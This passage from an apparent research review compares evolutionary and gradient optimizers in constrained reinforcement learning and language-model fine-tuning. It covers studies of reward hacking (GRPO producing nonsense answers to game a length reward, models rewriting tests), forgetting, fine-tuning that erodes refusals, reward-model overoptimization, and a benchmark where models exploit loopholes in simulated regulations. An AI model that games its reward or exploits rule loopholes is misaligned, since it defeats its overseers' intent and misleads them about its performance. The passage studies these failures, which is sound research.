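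This design can produce a compliant final policy after many violations. With $\rho=0.2$, up to 80 percent of candidates can break the limit in every iteration without the method returning to selection on cost. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to run each of those candidates. CPO, in contrast, collects its data with a single policy and is designed to keep that policy near the limit.

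Wen and Topcu compared their cross-entropy method with CPO and TRPO on a robot that has to find a goal region using only local sensors. Episodes last 30 steps, and each policy is a network with two hidden layers of 30 units. They tested four pairs of objective and constraint, repeated each experiment five times, and plotted the results against equivalent numbers of sampled trajectories. When the initial policy violated the constraint, the cross-entropy method found a policy that satisfied it in every experiment, while CPO either needed many more samples to find one or settled on a policy that violated the constraint.

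However, these constraints are unusual for a test of safety because they all require the robot to reach a goal. In two experiments it must do so in at least half of its episodes, and in a third it must spend at least five steps at the goal on average. In the fourth, it must reach the goal without entering a bad region in at least half of its episodes. In two of the experiments, avoiding the bad region is part of the reward, not the constraint. A robot that stands still away from the goal would satisfy a typical collision limit, but it violates all four of these constraints. The comparison therefore mostly measures which method finds the goal.

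CPO did worst when a constraint depended on the whole trajectory, for example on whether the robot had ever visited the goal. CPO must estimate how each action affects the cost, which is hard when the cost depends on events the robot can no longer observe. The cross-entropy method needs only the total cost of each episode. Ignoring when costs occur is usually a disadvantage for evolutionary methods, but it helped here.

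Wen and Topcu also repeated the first experiment starting with policies that already met the safety limit. Both methods broke the limit early in training. CPO then followed roughly the same path as before, while the cross-entropy method returned to compliance much faster than when it had started with policies that violated the limit.

Two NIPS reviewers of *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) noted that it used only one task, and one of them asked about the simulated robots from the CPO paper. Wen and Topcu expect their method to need more samples than gradient methods, especially in high-dimensional systems. Its success with small networks may not carry over to simulated robots such as the ant or the humanoid.

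Other researchers use a similar ranking to plan actions. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a planner tries out candidate sequences of actions in a learned model of the environment. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, report that their method had far fewer violations than earlier methods in Safety Gym, a set of robot navigation tasks, and needed several orders of magnitude less experience than constrained methods without a model. But a model lets the planner reject dangerous actions before the robot takes them, so the optimizer may account for little of the improvement.

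### An evolving population with a gradient learner

Hu and colleagues tested their hybrid on five standard simulated robots, with average torque limited to 0.4. In the hybrid, an evolving population generates experience for a soft actor-critic (SAC) learner, a gradient method that reuses stored data. The learner's policy is the final policy. They compared the hybrid with two gradient methods, each trained for a million steps: RCPO, which is SAC with a Lagrangian multiplier, and IPO, which is PPO with a penalty that grows steeply near the limit. They did not include PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier or CPO.

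| | Wen and Topcu | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary part | Searches policy parameters directly | Supplies data to a gradient learner |
| Gradient baselines | CPO, TRPO | RCPO, IPO |
| Tasks | One navigation task, four objective–constraint pairs | Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper, Swimmer |
| Repeats | 5 | 5 test runs at each check; number of training seeds not given |
| Final cost | Within the limit in all four; CPO over it in some | Hybrid within the limit in three of five; baselines only in Ant |
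| Reward | Above every compliant policy from CPO or TRPO in the fourth experiment | About equal to RCPO in Ant |

Ant is a weak test because even a hybrid with no constraint stayed within the torque limit. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d every method exceeded the limit, though Hu and colleagues' hybrid exceeded it least. The evidence that their hybrid complies better therefore comes from Hopper and Swimmer, where it was the only method to meet the limit.

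The penalty strengths in these runs also differed greatly. RCPO's multiplier started at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.00001. If torque is the size of a motor command, which can't exceed 1, the excess over the limit is at most 0.6, so one update adds at most 0.000006. With one update per 1,000-step episode, the multiplier would reach no more than 0.007 by the end of training. In the hybrid, each member of the population starts with a random multiplier between 0 and 1, which the learner applies to that member's experience. These multipliers average about 0.5 at the start, 500 times RCPO's. The stronger penalty could explain much of the hybrid's better compliance.

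Including the constraint in the ranking also seems to have helped, since a version that kept the multipliers but ignored the constraint during selection did worse than the full hybrid on most tasks. Hu and colleagues also ran hybrids that put a large fixed penalty in the gradient learner and selected on reward alone. In HalfCheetah, violations dropped quickly at first, then rose along with reward between 100,000 and 500,000 steps. As with population-based training, selecting on a score that left out the constraint could undo what the gradient learner had been trained to do.

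The published curves show results for the agent in test runs, so they don't count violations by the rest of the population. They also don't show what would happen in a longer run. Achiam and colleagues used 100,000 steps per iteration in Ant-Circle, so a million steps would have covered only ten iterations, and the spike at iteration 350 came after about 35 million steps. A gradient method that looks stable in a short test could still break the limit later, when the agent learns a faster way to move.

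Evolutionary methods can also have formal guarantees. *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization* (Diouane, Lucchi and Patil, 2022) proves convergence for an evolution strategy with noisy objectives and constraints, and tests it on control tasks. The guarantee applies to where the search ends up, so the search may still violate constraints along the way.

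### The spread within each family

The same gradient method can learn very different behavior when only the size of a fixed penalty changes. Achiam and colleagues trained TRPO with fixed penalties in Ant-Circle. With a penalty of 1, the ant earned high reward but incurred very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 it kept its cost low but never learned to earn reward.

Results also differ on which gradient method satisfies constraints better. Achiam and colleagues found CPO more reliable than their Lagrangian baseline, and the shielding experiments had the same result. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier as better than CPO at satisfying constraints. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because the comparisons used different tasks and implementations, and the Lagrangian baseline in the CPO paper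 was not PPO. However, an evolutionary method could look safer than one gradient baseline but not another.

Evolutionary methods vary just as much. The same kind of population can help enforce a limit or leave it unenforced, depending on whether the ranking counts constraint violations. The two studies that directly compared evolutionary and gradient methods used different limits and reported mostly curves, so the gap between the families can't be measured on a common scale. The differences they found are no clearer than those from changing a penalty or a selection rule within one family.

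### Reward given up below the limit

Achiam and colleagues observed clear conservatism in the point robot when they started the Lagrangian multiplier at 1,000 instead of zero. The policy met the constraint but could earn substantially less reward than CPO did under the same limit. Increasing the multiplier's learning rate can have a similar effect, because the multiplier rises too much after each violation.

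Keeping a margin doesn't have to be expensive. The method of Gao and colleagues requires

$$J_C+q\le d,$$

where $J_C$ is the predicted average cost and $q$ is a margin estimated from the most costly samples. In the navigation tasks it reached the permitted region quickly and stayed there, with returns comparable to CPO's. Two other methods designed to avoid violations earned less. When Gao and colleagues replaced the estimated margin with a constant one, the policy still complied but lost reward. So the price of caution depended on how the method chose its margin, even though all the methods learned by gradients.

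Neither study that compared the two directly found that evolutionary methods give up more reward than gradient methods. In Wen and Topcu's fourth experiment, TRPO with a fixed penalty of 100 either broke the limit or stayed far inside it. The cross-entropy method earned more reward than any compliant policy from TRPO or CPO. On the Ant task, Hu and colleagues' hybrid method matched RCPO, while IPO met the constraint but earned the lowest reward of all.

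These results don't test the prediction that an evolution strategy's noise creates a safety margin. Cross-entropy selection discards bad candidates instead of averaging over them. Its distribution can also narrow as the elite candidates become more alike, so the search could end close to a constraint limit. Wen and Topcu's curves show averages over the learned distribution, which include any remaining parameter noise. Measuring the margin would require testing the policy at the center of that distribution.

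One of the NIPS reviewers suggested testing ordinary cross-entropy search with a Lagrangian multiplier, which would help separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the constraint method. If the search oscillated as much as a gradient method with the same multiplier, the advantage Wen and Topcu found would probably come from their ranking rule. If it satisfied the constraints much better than the gradient method at the same reward and with the same amount of simulation, the optimizer would be the more likely explanation.

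## Evolution strategies and policy gradients in language model fine-tuning

Language models allow a closer comparison than simulated robots do, because researchers can give both optimizers the same trained model, prompts and reward. When Qiu and colleagues did this with their reward for short answers, GRPO, the policy gradient method, sometimes gamed the reward, and the evolution strategy did not. This is the most direct published evidence that the optimizer affects specification gaming in a large network. But the experiment was small, and later studies found that an evolution strategy can do more damage to abilities the reward doesn't measure.

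### Rewarding short answers

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on two prompts. One asked for the sum 3 + 5. The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with "No" as the target answer. Both methods made 1,000 updates, each using 30 answers per prompt. GRPO sampled all 30 from the model, while the evolution strategy took one from each of 30 copies of it. The researchers ran each setting four times. To test the models, they sampled 20 answers to each of eight other questions, such as what the capital of France is.

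The table shows the settings that averaged a test reward above 0.85. A reward of 1 means that every answer had the target length, and 0 means a miss of 2,000 characters. Even with the best setting (0.919), answers missed the target by about 160 characters on average. The KL divergence is measured from the starting model on the test questions.

| Method | KL penalty | Parameter noise | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
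|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | none | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | none | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | none | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None reported |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | none | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None reported |
| Evolution strategy | none | 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| Evolution strategy | none | 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

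With a KL penalty of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short answers made of nonsense symbols. The evolution strategy reached similar rewards without doing so, although its score had no term to keep it near the starting model. The comparison is fair because the rewards were similar. It would not have been fair at GRPO's two lowest learning rates, where GRPO barely shortened the answers regardless of the penalty.

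A small KL penalty was enough to stop the gaming without visibly reducing reward. GRPO earned its best reward with a penalty of 0.0167. Stronger penalties did reduce reward, and no setting of 0.0774 or higher passed the 0.85 cutoff. A penalty of 0.0278 also failed, although it lies between two that passed, so differences between neighboring settings are probably mostly noise.

The averages leave out every run that gamed the reward, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. Calculating a spread takes at least two runs that weren't hacked, so at most two of the four runs in each of the first two rows can have been hacked. Between two and four of the eight GRPO runs were therefore hacked, compared with none of the eight evolution strategy runs in the table. If the optimizer made no difference and four of these 16 runs were bound to fail, all four would be GRPO runs about 4 percent of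 the time. With two failures, both would be GRPO runs 23 percent of the time. The result is suggestive, but a few more runs could change it. The post *Replacing RL w Parameter Based Evolutionary Strategies*, which discusses the paper's first version, also mentions a couple of bad answers from the evolution strategy, though far fewer than from GRPO.

Distance from the starting model doesn't explain the difference by itself. Among the runs with reported KL divergences, the GRPO runs with a penalty of 0.0167 moved furthest, at 1.59, and the paper reports no gaming in them. The evolution strategy with wider noise moved about as far as the unpenalized GRPO runs that showed no gaming. The hacked runs may have moved further than any of these, but the paper gives no KL values for them.

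### Two explanations for the difference

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that an evolution strategy optimizes the average reward of many noisy copies of the model, and a hacked solution usually isn't surrounded by other good solutions. The second is that GRPO draws a random token at every step, which gives it more chances to sample one that games the reward. The experiment can't separate their effects, because switching from GRPO to the evolution strategy both moved the noise into the parameters and removed the random choice of tokens.

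A stray symbol gets exactly the same reward as "8", so the reward doesn't push either optimizer toward nonsense over "8", and the outcome depends on which short answer training finds first. Early in training, when most answers are long, a stray symbol scores higher than almost any other answer. If 29 of GRPO's 30 answers are equally long and one is a single symbol, that one gets an advantage of $\sqrt{29}\approx5.4$, and the update makes that symbol more likely. Each run draws 60,000 answers. If one in 100,000 would be a lone symbol before training has any effect, the chance of drawing at least one is about 45 percent.

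A copy in the evolution strategy can produce the symbol only if its noise makes the symbol the most probable first token. Such a copy would also get a score of 5.4. But the learning rate in these runs is half the noise width, so the update would move the model only

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{5.4}{30}\approx0.09$$

of the way toward it. The next 30 copies have new noise, and the symbol may not appear again. Copies that answer a little more briefly than the others are far more common, and their shorter answers are ones the starting model already considered likely. This favors the second explanation. It would also make the result depend partly on how the copies choose tokens, which a designer can change. An evolution strategy can sample its answers, whereas GRPO can't do without sampling, because 30 identical answers would give it nothing to compare.

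Several commenters on *Replacing RL w Parameter Based Evolutionary Strategies* doubt the first explanation. One points out that both methods estimate the slope of the average reward. This commenter would be surprised if the methods differed in something as high-level as reward hacking. Another accepts that wide noise favors broad regions of good solutions but sees no reason for hacks to lie in narrow ones, since hacks aren't a separate category in the model or the reward function.

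Some evidence suggests that a hack could survive noise well. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO concentrated a model's probabilities on fewer outputs during training, while an evolution strategy left them about as spread out as before. A GRPO model that has learned to give its nonsense symbol a probability near 1 might keep producing it after a small change to the model's parameters.

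As a check, a commenter proposed measuring how the reward around a hacked solution changes as the noise grows. Someone could add noise of width 0.001 to one of the hacked GRPO models and see whether its answers stay short. If they do, the noise would not have steered the evolution strategy away from that solution, and the strategy's good behavior must come from not finding it. A second check is to train the evolution strategy with sampled answers. If nonsense then appears, choosing the most probable token had been preventing it.

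Nobody seems to have run either check or repeated the original experiment, although Qiu and colleagues kept the claim about reward hacking in the abstract of their conference version. Repeating it with another reward would require a task where GRPO does hack the reward, which it doesn't do on every task. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes failed attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It would also help to choose a task where the exploit earns a higher reward than honest work, as when a model can't solve a programming problem but can rewrite the tests. The short-answer task offered no higher reward for hacking, so it didn't test whether the evolution strategy would still avoid an exploit that earned more.

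### Abilities the reward doesn't measure

A model trained on one task can get worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared forgetting under an evolution strategy and under GRPO, a policy-gradient method. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The model trained with the evolution strategy nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 updates. Its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that, to about 10 percent below its best level, while the GRPO-trained model's accuracy stayed stable.

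This comparison covers one model, one training task and one test of other abilities. GRPO used a small KL penalty of 0.001 and the evolution strategy used none, so the constraint changed along with the optimizer.

The study also shows that the two optimizers can rank differently depending on how well the GRPO runs go. On Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, the evolution strategy scored 15.2 percent in Abdi and colleagues' experiments and 16.8 percent in Qiu and colleagues'. GRPO scored 37.6 percent in the first study and at most 14.9 percent in the second, although both used the same software library.

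*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* removed the difference in constraints by turning off GRPO's KL penalty. Its authors trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in a row, with 200 prompts each: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. On single tasks, the two methods reached roughly similar accuracy. These are the results after the whole sequence:

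| | Starting model | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved by the weights | 0 | 173.0 | 1.84 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), % | 77.5 | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval), % | 79.7 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

The evolution strategy lost 3.7 points on MMLU, dropping further after every task, while GRPO gained 0.8. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The MMLU loss is more reliable evidence because MMLU has thousands of questions. IFEval has only about 540 prompts, so changes of one or two points there could be due to chance.

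The evolution strategy also lost more of what it learned early in the sequence. Its Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5 percent just after training on that task to 64.9 percent at the end, although the final figure varied by almost 9 points between runs. GRPO's went from 69.2 to 70.5 percent. In a single repeat with Llama-3.2-3B, the evolution strategy's Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4 to 20.3 percent, while GRPO's rose from 37.8 to 40.3 percent.

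GRPO therefore had smaller side effects on most of these measures, even without a KL penalty. Its training still limited updates in several other ways, including clipping changes in probability, capping the gradient size and lowering the learning rate over time. These limits could explain some of its advantage.

### How random drift adds up

After each of the four tasks, the evolution strategy's weights had moved 87 to 107 times as far from the starting model as GRPO's. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* accounts for nearly all of that distance with a short calculation that does not use the reward.

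Consider a parameter that has no effect on the reward. At each update, the evolution strategy moves it by

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i\varepsilon_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, $z_i$ the normalized score of copy $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ the noise that copy added to the parameter. The scores have nothing to do with this noise, so the average movement is zero. The squares of the normalized scores add up to $N$, which makes the variance of the movement $\alpha^2/N$. Independent movements add their variances. Over $T$ updates and $d$ such parameters, the expected squared distance is therefore

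$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2=\frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}.$$

The experiment used $\alpha=0.00075$, about 4 billion parameters, 100 updates per task and 30 copies, which gives

$$\frac{0.00075^2\times4\times10^9\times100}{30}=7{,}500,\qquad\sqrt{7{,}500}\approx86.6.$$

The measured distance after the first task was 87.3. For the later tasks, the formula gives 122.5, 150.0 and 173.2, and the measured distances were 122.8, 150.0 and 173.0.

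Almost all of the movement would also occur if the model's scores were random numbers. The part that improves the model's answers is too small to show up in the total, so the ratio of about 100 between the optimizers is a poor guide to how much behavior changed. The ratio also depends on settings. If the learning rate for evolution strategies fell steadily to zero during each task, as GRPO's did, the squared distance would be a third as large.

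Drift does matter for abilities that the reward leaves out. With the learning rate at half the noise width, the drift in each parameter compares with the noise as follows:

$$\frac{\alpha\sqrt{T/N}}{\sigma}=\frac12\sqrt{\frac TN}.$$

With 30 copies, after 120 updates the model has drifted about as far from its starting point as each noisy copy is from the current model. Training repeatedly tests whether noise of this size ruins the trained task, but not whether it harms the model's other abilities. After all four tasks, the drift is 1.8 times the noise.

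This suggests a way to forecast the effect of training with little compute. Before training, a developer could add noise of the planned width to the starting model and run whatever tests matter. If the scores drop, about 120 updates might lower them too. The forecast assumes that the drift acts like random noise, and there is some evidence that it does. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* moved a model along the evolution strategy's direction and along random directions, and the model's scores on MMLU and IFEval fell in similar ways. GRPO's direction lowered them faster per unit of distance, but GRPO traveled only one or two units.

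### KL divergence on and off the trained task

The studies seem to disagree about which optimizer changes a model's outputs more. In the short-answer experiment, the evolution strategy had a KL divergence of 0.27 at a reward of 0.889, and GRPO had 1.38 at a reward of 0.881. Qiu and colleagues treat a low KL divergence as a sign that the model has kept its earlier abilities. Abdi and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the evolution strategy's KL divergence rising during training as its HellaSwag accuracy fell.

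Most of the disagreement goes away when we separate the trained task from the other tasks. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* reports an average KL divergence on Countdown, right after training on it, of 0.21 for the evolution strategy and 0.38 for GRPO, which agrees with the short-answer result. But training on mathematics then changed the model's chemistry answers by a median of 0.31 under the evolution strategy and 0.01 under GRPO. Over the whole sequence, the average change on the other tasks was 53 percent of the change on the trained task for the evolution strategy and 23 percent for GRPO.

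Those percentages come from three runs and vary widely, with standard deviations of 41 and 11 points. GRPO could also cause large changes on tasks it wasn't training. In one run, chemistry training changed the BoolQ answers by 4.4, compared with 0.04 in the median run.

The eight test questions in the short-answer experiment were much like the two training prompts, so they were a weak test of other abilities. The task may also have limited the drift, because once all 30 copies give equally short answers to both prompts, their scores tie, the normalized scores are zero and the weights stop changing. Ties are much rarer with 200 Countdown puzzles. This explanation would fit Qiu and colleagues' observation that weight changes on Countdown looked like a random walk, while the short-answer task produced more small changes than a random walk would.

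The choice of constraint depends on which prompts the optimizer changes outputs for. GRPO's KL penalty is measured on the training prompts, where GRPO changes the model most. The same penalty in an evolution strategy's score would miss much of the drift, which also affects answers to questions outside the training set. An evolution strategy needs either a KL penalty measured on a separate, varied set of prompts or a limit on the weights.

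### How much of the forgetting is avoidable

Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the short-answer experiment, tested a limit on the weights in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. Their company, Cognizant, describes the results in *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026). With 30 copies, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by about 5 points on average. With 256 copies, it hardly fell at all. The drift formula predicts a change in this direction, since using 8.5 times as many copies divides the squared distance by 8.5.

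Running 256 copies is expensive, so they also tried pulling the weights back toward the starting model after each update. In its simplest form, such a step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\lambda(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ a small number. A parameter that doesn't affect the reward then stops drifting outward indefinitely. Its typical distance levels off at about what free drift would reach in $1/(2\lambda)$ updates, so $\lambda=0.01$ would hold it at the level of 50 updates. In the experiments, a pull of this kind reduced the average loss with 30 copies to nearly zero, kept the performance on the trained task and added only 1 to 2 percent to the running time.

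The weights still moved much further than GRPO's, but the KL divergence on earlier tasks became comparable. This is good evidence that distance alone doesn't cause forgetting. It also means the difference in side effects between the optimizers depends heavily on whether the evolution strategy has a constraint suited to it.

Cognizant also defends the evolution strategy by pointing out that HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 updates of one Countdown run, then returned to about its original level by the end. Free random drift doesn't explain this recovery, because the expected distance from the starting point only grows. But accuracy kept declining in the runs of Abdi and colleagues, so a developer can't count on recovery. Cognizant adds that GRPO causes forgetting too, since training with it on logical reasoning substantially reduced performance in mathematics.

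Ba and colleagues found little forgetting with either optimizer. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using about the same amount of computation for each method. The evolution strategy moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. The average scores on five other tasks changed as follows, when each model gave a single answer per question:

| Change in points | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
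|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 |

GRPO did slightly better in all three cases. But when a question counted as solved if any of 32 sampled answers was right, the evolution strategy did better than the starting model in all three cases and GRPO did worse. GRPO had made the models more consistent and less varied, so they could no longer solve some questions they had previously solved occasionally. Whether this counts as forgetting depends on whether the user will sample one answer or many.

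Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier findings to overfitting, since Abdi and colleagues used only 200 training examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained with GRPO on the same 200 examples kept its HellaSwag accuracy. If small training sets are the cause, they must harm evolution strategies more than GRPO, which would be a difference between the optimizers.

### Refusals and other safety training

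Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken this behavior even when the new task is harmless. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes that a provider who checks only performance on the task won't notice the loss. A reward for arithmetic or short answers doesn't measure refusals, just as it doesn't measure MMLU performance.

Qiu and colleagues argue that models trained with evolution strategies are less likely to lose the ethical guardrails of the starting model, because the method is less prone to reward hacking. Their experiments do not test this, and the earlier work they cite for it measured how well simulated robots withstood noise in their parameters. A model can also lose its refusals through drift without any reward hacking, and evolution strategies have done worse on drift.

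As of December 2026, no published study seems to have measured refusals or emergent misalignment in models trained with an evolution strategy. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) provides evidence that the training method can matter. It compared six methods on four safety-trained models and found that ORPO was the most effective at undoing the safety training and DPO was the best at restoring it. All six methods use example answers or preferences between answers, so the ranking can't be extended to GRPO or evolution strategies.

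The existing results on other abilities don't settle the question either. Training with the evolution strategy reduced general knowledge and may have improved instruction following, and refusal could follow either pattern or neither. The drift calculation suggests that random changes to the weights should rarely affect how the model responds to requests it refuses with near certainty. They should matter most for borderline requests, where the model could start answering some harmful questions it used to refuse and refusing some harmless ones it used to answer. A test that counted only harmful answers would miss the new refusals.

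The reward can also affect refusals under either optimizer. For example, a reward for brevity favors a curt refusal or a short harmful answer over a refusal with an explanation, which is longer. Comparing refusals at equal reward would help separate this effect from that of the drift.

Stopping training early may be the simplest protection against emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and the models usually mastered the training task before it developed. Stopping at that point avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 percent of task performance. For closed models, a lower learning rate removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment.

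Both measures should also limit an evolution strategy's drift, since the distance grows with $\alpha\sqrt T$. In the Countdown run of Abdi and colleagues, stopping after 200 updates would have preserved almost all the accuracy and avoided the later losses on HellaSwag. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, 300 updates per task gave higher scores on single tasks than 100 did, but clearly hurt performance on earlier tasks in the sequence. No one has yet tested whether early stopping would also protect refusals. Cognizant says it will study safety-related behavior next.

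## Searching over prompts and outputs compared with training the weights

Developers can also raise a language model's score without changing its weights, by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, or by searching for a better prompt. Several studies compare these searches with reinforcement learning (RL) on the same flawed reward. They find differences in reward gaming, but most of the studies change both the optimizer and whether it acts on text or weights at the same time.

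### Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared this with PPO, a policy gradient method, using the same reward models for both.

Getting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model was used instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained to predict its choices. A smaller model's score served as the proxy reward, and the large model's score served as the true reward.

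With both optimizers, the true reward rose at first and later fell while the proxy reward kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. For both, $\beta$ was smaller with a larger reward model, which delays the decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and loses all its gains at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and loses all its gains at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

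A likely cause of the decline is that the proxy becomes less accurate on unusual answers, which both optimizers produce more often as optimization continues. Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers by the proxy would still raise the true reward, though by less than the proxy score rises.

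Both the improvement in true reward and its later decline took far more KL divergence with RL than with best-of-n. For best-of-n the divergence is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, which is only about 10 when $n$ is 60,000. Best-of-n also limits how much more likely an answer can become. An answer with probability $p$ in the starting model has a probability of at most $np$ afterward, because it has to be among the $n$ samples. With $n=1{,}000$, a one-in-a-million answer stays below one in a thousand. RL has no such limit, because once training has sampled the answer and rewarded it, later updates can keep raising its probability. For example, 76 successive increases of 20 percent multiply it by about a million.

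This doesn't mean that RL leads to more reward gaming. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare optimizers, because a change to the model can increase divergence without affecting the proxy or true reward. At equal proxy reward, RL and best-of-n looked much more alike. RL had a larger gap between proxy and true reward early on, but later reached a higher true reward than best-of-n. These results come from one set of tasks and mostly default PPO settings.

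Adding a KL penalty to the RL runs had the same effect on true reward as stopping them early. The runs ended closer to the starting model, but their true reward at any given distance from it was no higher. Their proxy reward at a given distance was higher, so the gap between proxy and true reward grew. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the settings.

A small KL penalty seemed to be enough in the short-answer experiment, perhaps because the hack there earned no more reward than a correct answer. Even a weak pull toward the starting model could then shift the model toward the correct answer. But a learned reward model can score a bad answer above a good one, and then a weak penalty isn't enough.

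### Later work on the same comparison

Newer results suggest that much of the difference in KL divergence comes from training weights, and little of it from what RL tries to maximize. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest reward that any method can reach at a given divergence. The best possible policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer $y$, multiplies it by

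$$e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ the strength of the KL penalty. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to this limit at every divergence tested. PPO, GRPO and DPO, which trains directly on preferences between answers, all fell well short of it. Best-of-n is an expensive way to get there, since the far end of the range took almost 10,000 answers per prompt.

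Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, approximated the policy that RL with a KL penalty would reach if it worked perfectly. They did this without training the policy, by sampling 8,192 answers to each prompt and reweighting them by the formula above. They then varied $M$, the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the best true reward almost equally well for best-of-n and the reweighted policy ($R^2$ of 0.992 and 0.991 with the smallest reward model).

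Their theory gives a limit on the gain in true reward that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Beyond a certain point, moving further from the starting model brings nothing unless the proxy has learned from more data, and data helps slowly. The 500-fold increase in the experiment raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent. The limit applies to any optimizer that learns about the true reward only through those comparisons.

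The formula for the ideal policy also shows how an error in the reward leads to gaming. If the proxy overrates an answer by 1 point, the policy makes that answer $e^{1/\lambda}$ times too likely compared with an answer the proxy rates correctly. That is about 2.7 times for $\lambda=1$ and about 22,000 times for $\lambda=0.1$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not measure gaming, so their results don't show whether PPO and GRPO game less because they fall short of the limit.

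True reward can also decline without a policy gradient. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve that describes overoptimization in RL also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

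### Finding loopholes in simulated rules

These experiments put no constraint on the model apart from the KL penalty. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, gave the model explicit rules to obey. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems from areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two historical systems reconstruct real regulations as they stood before authorities closed known loopholes. Twenty synthetic systems contain planted loopholes, and twenty fictional systems move the synthetic ones to invented worlds with the same rules and scoring.

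For the RL runs, each round works as follows:

1. The model reads the regulation, the scoring rules and a list of prohibitions, then writes six plans in ordinary language. Nothing in the prompt asks for loopholes.
2. A second language model translates each plan into a fixed set of actions, simulates the consequences and calculates a score.
3. A plan that breaks a listed prohibition earns nothing. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six.
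4. The system adds a prohibition for each loophole that succeeded.

A plan that respects every prohibition while defeating the purpose of the regulation is a clear case of constraint exploitation.

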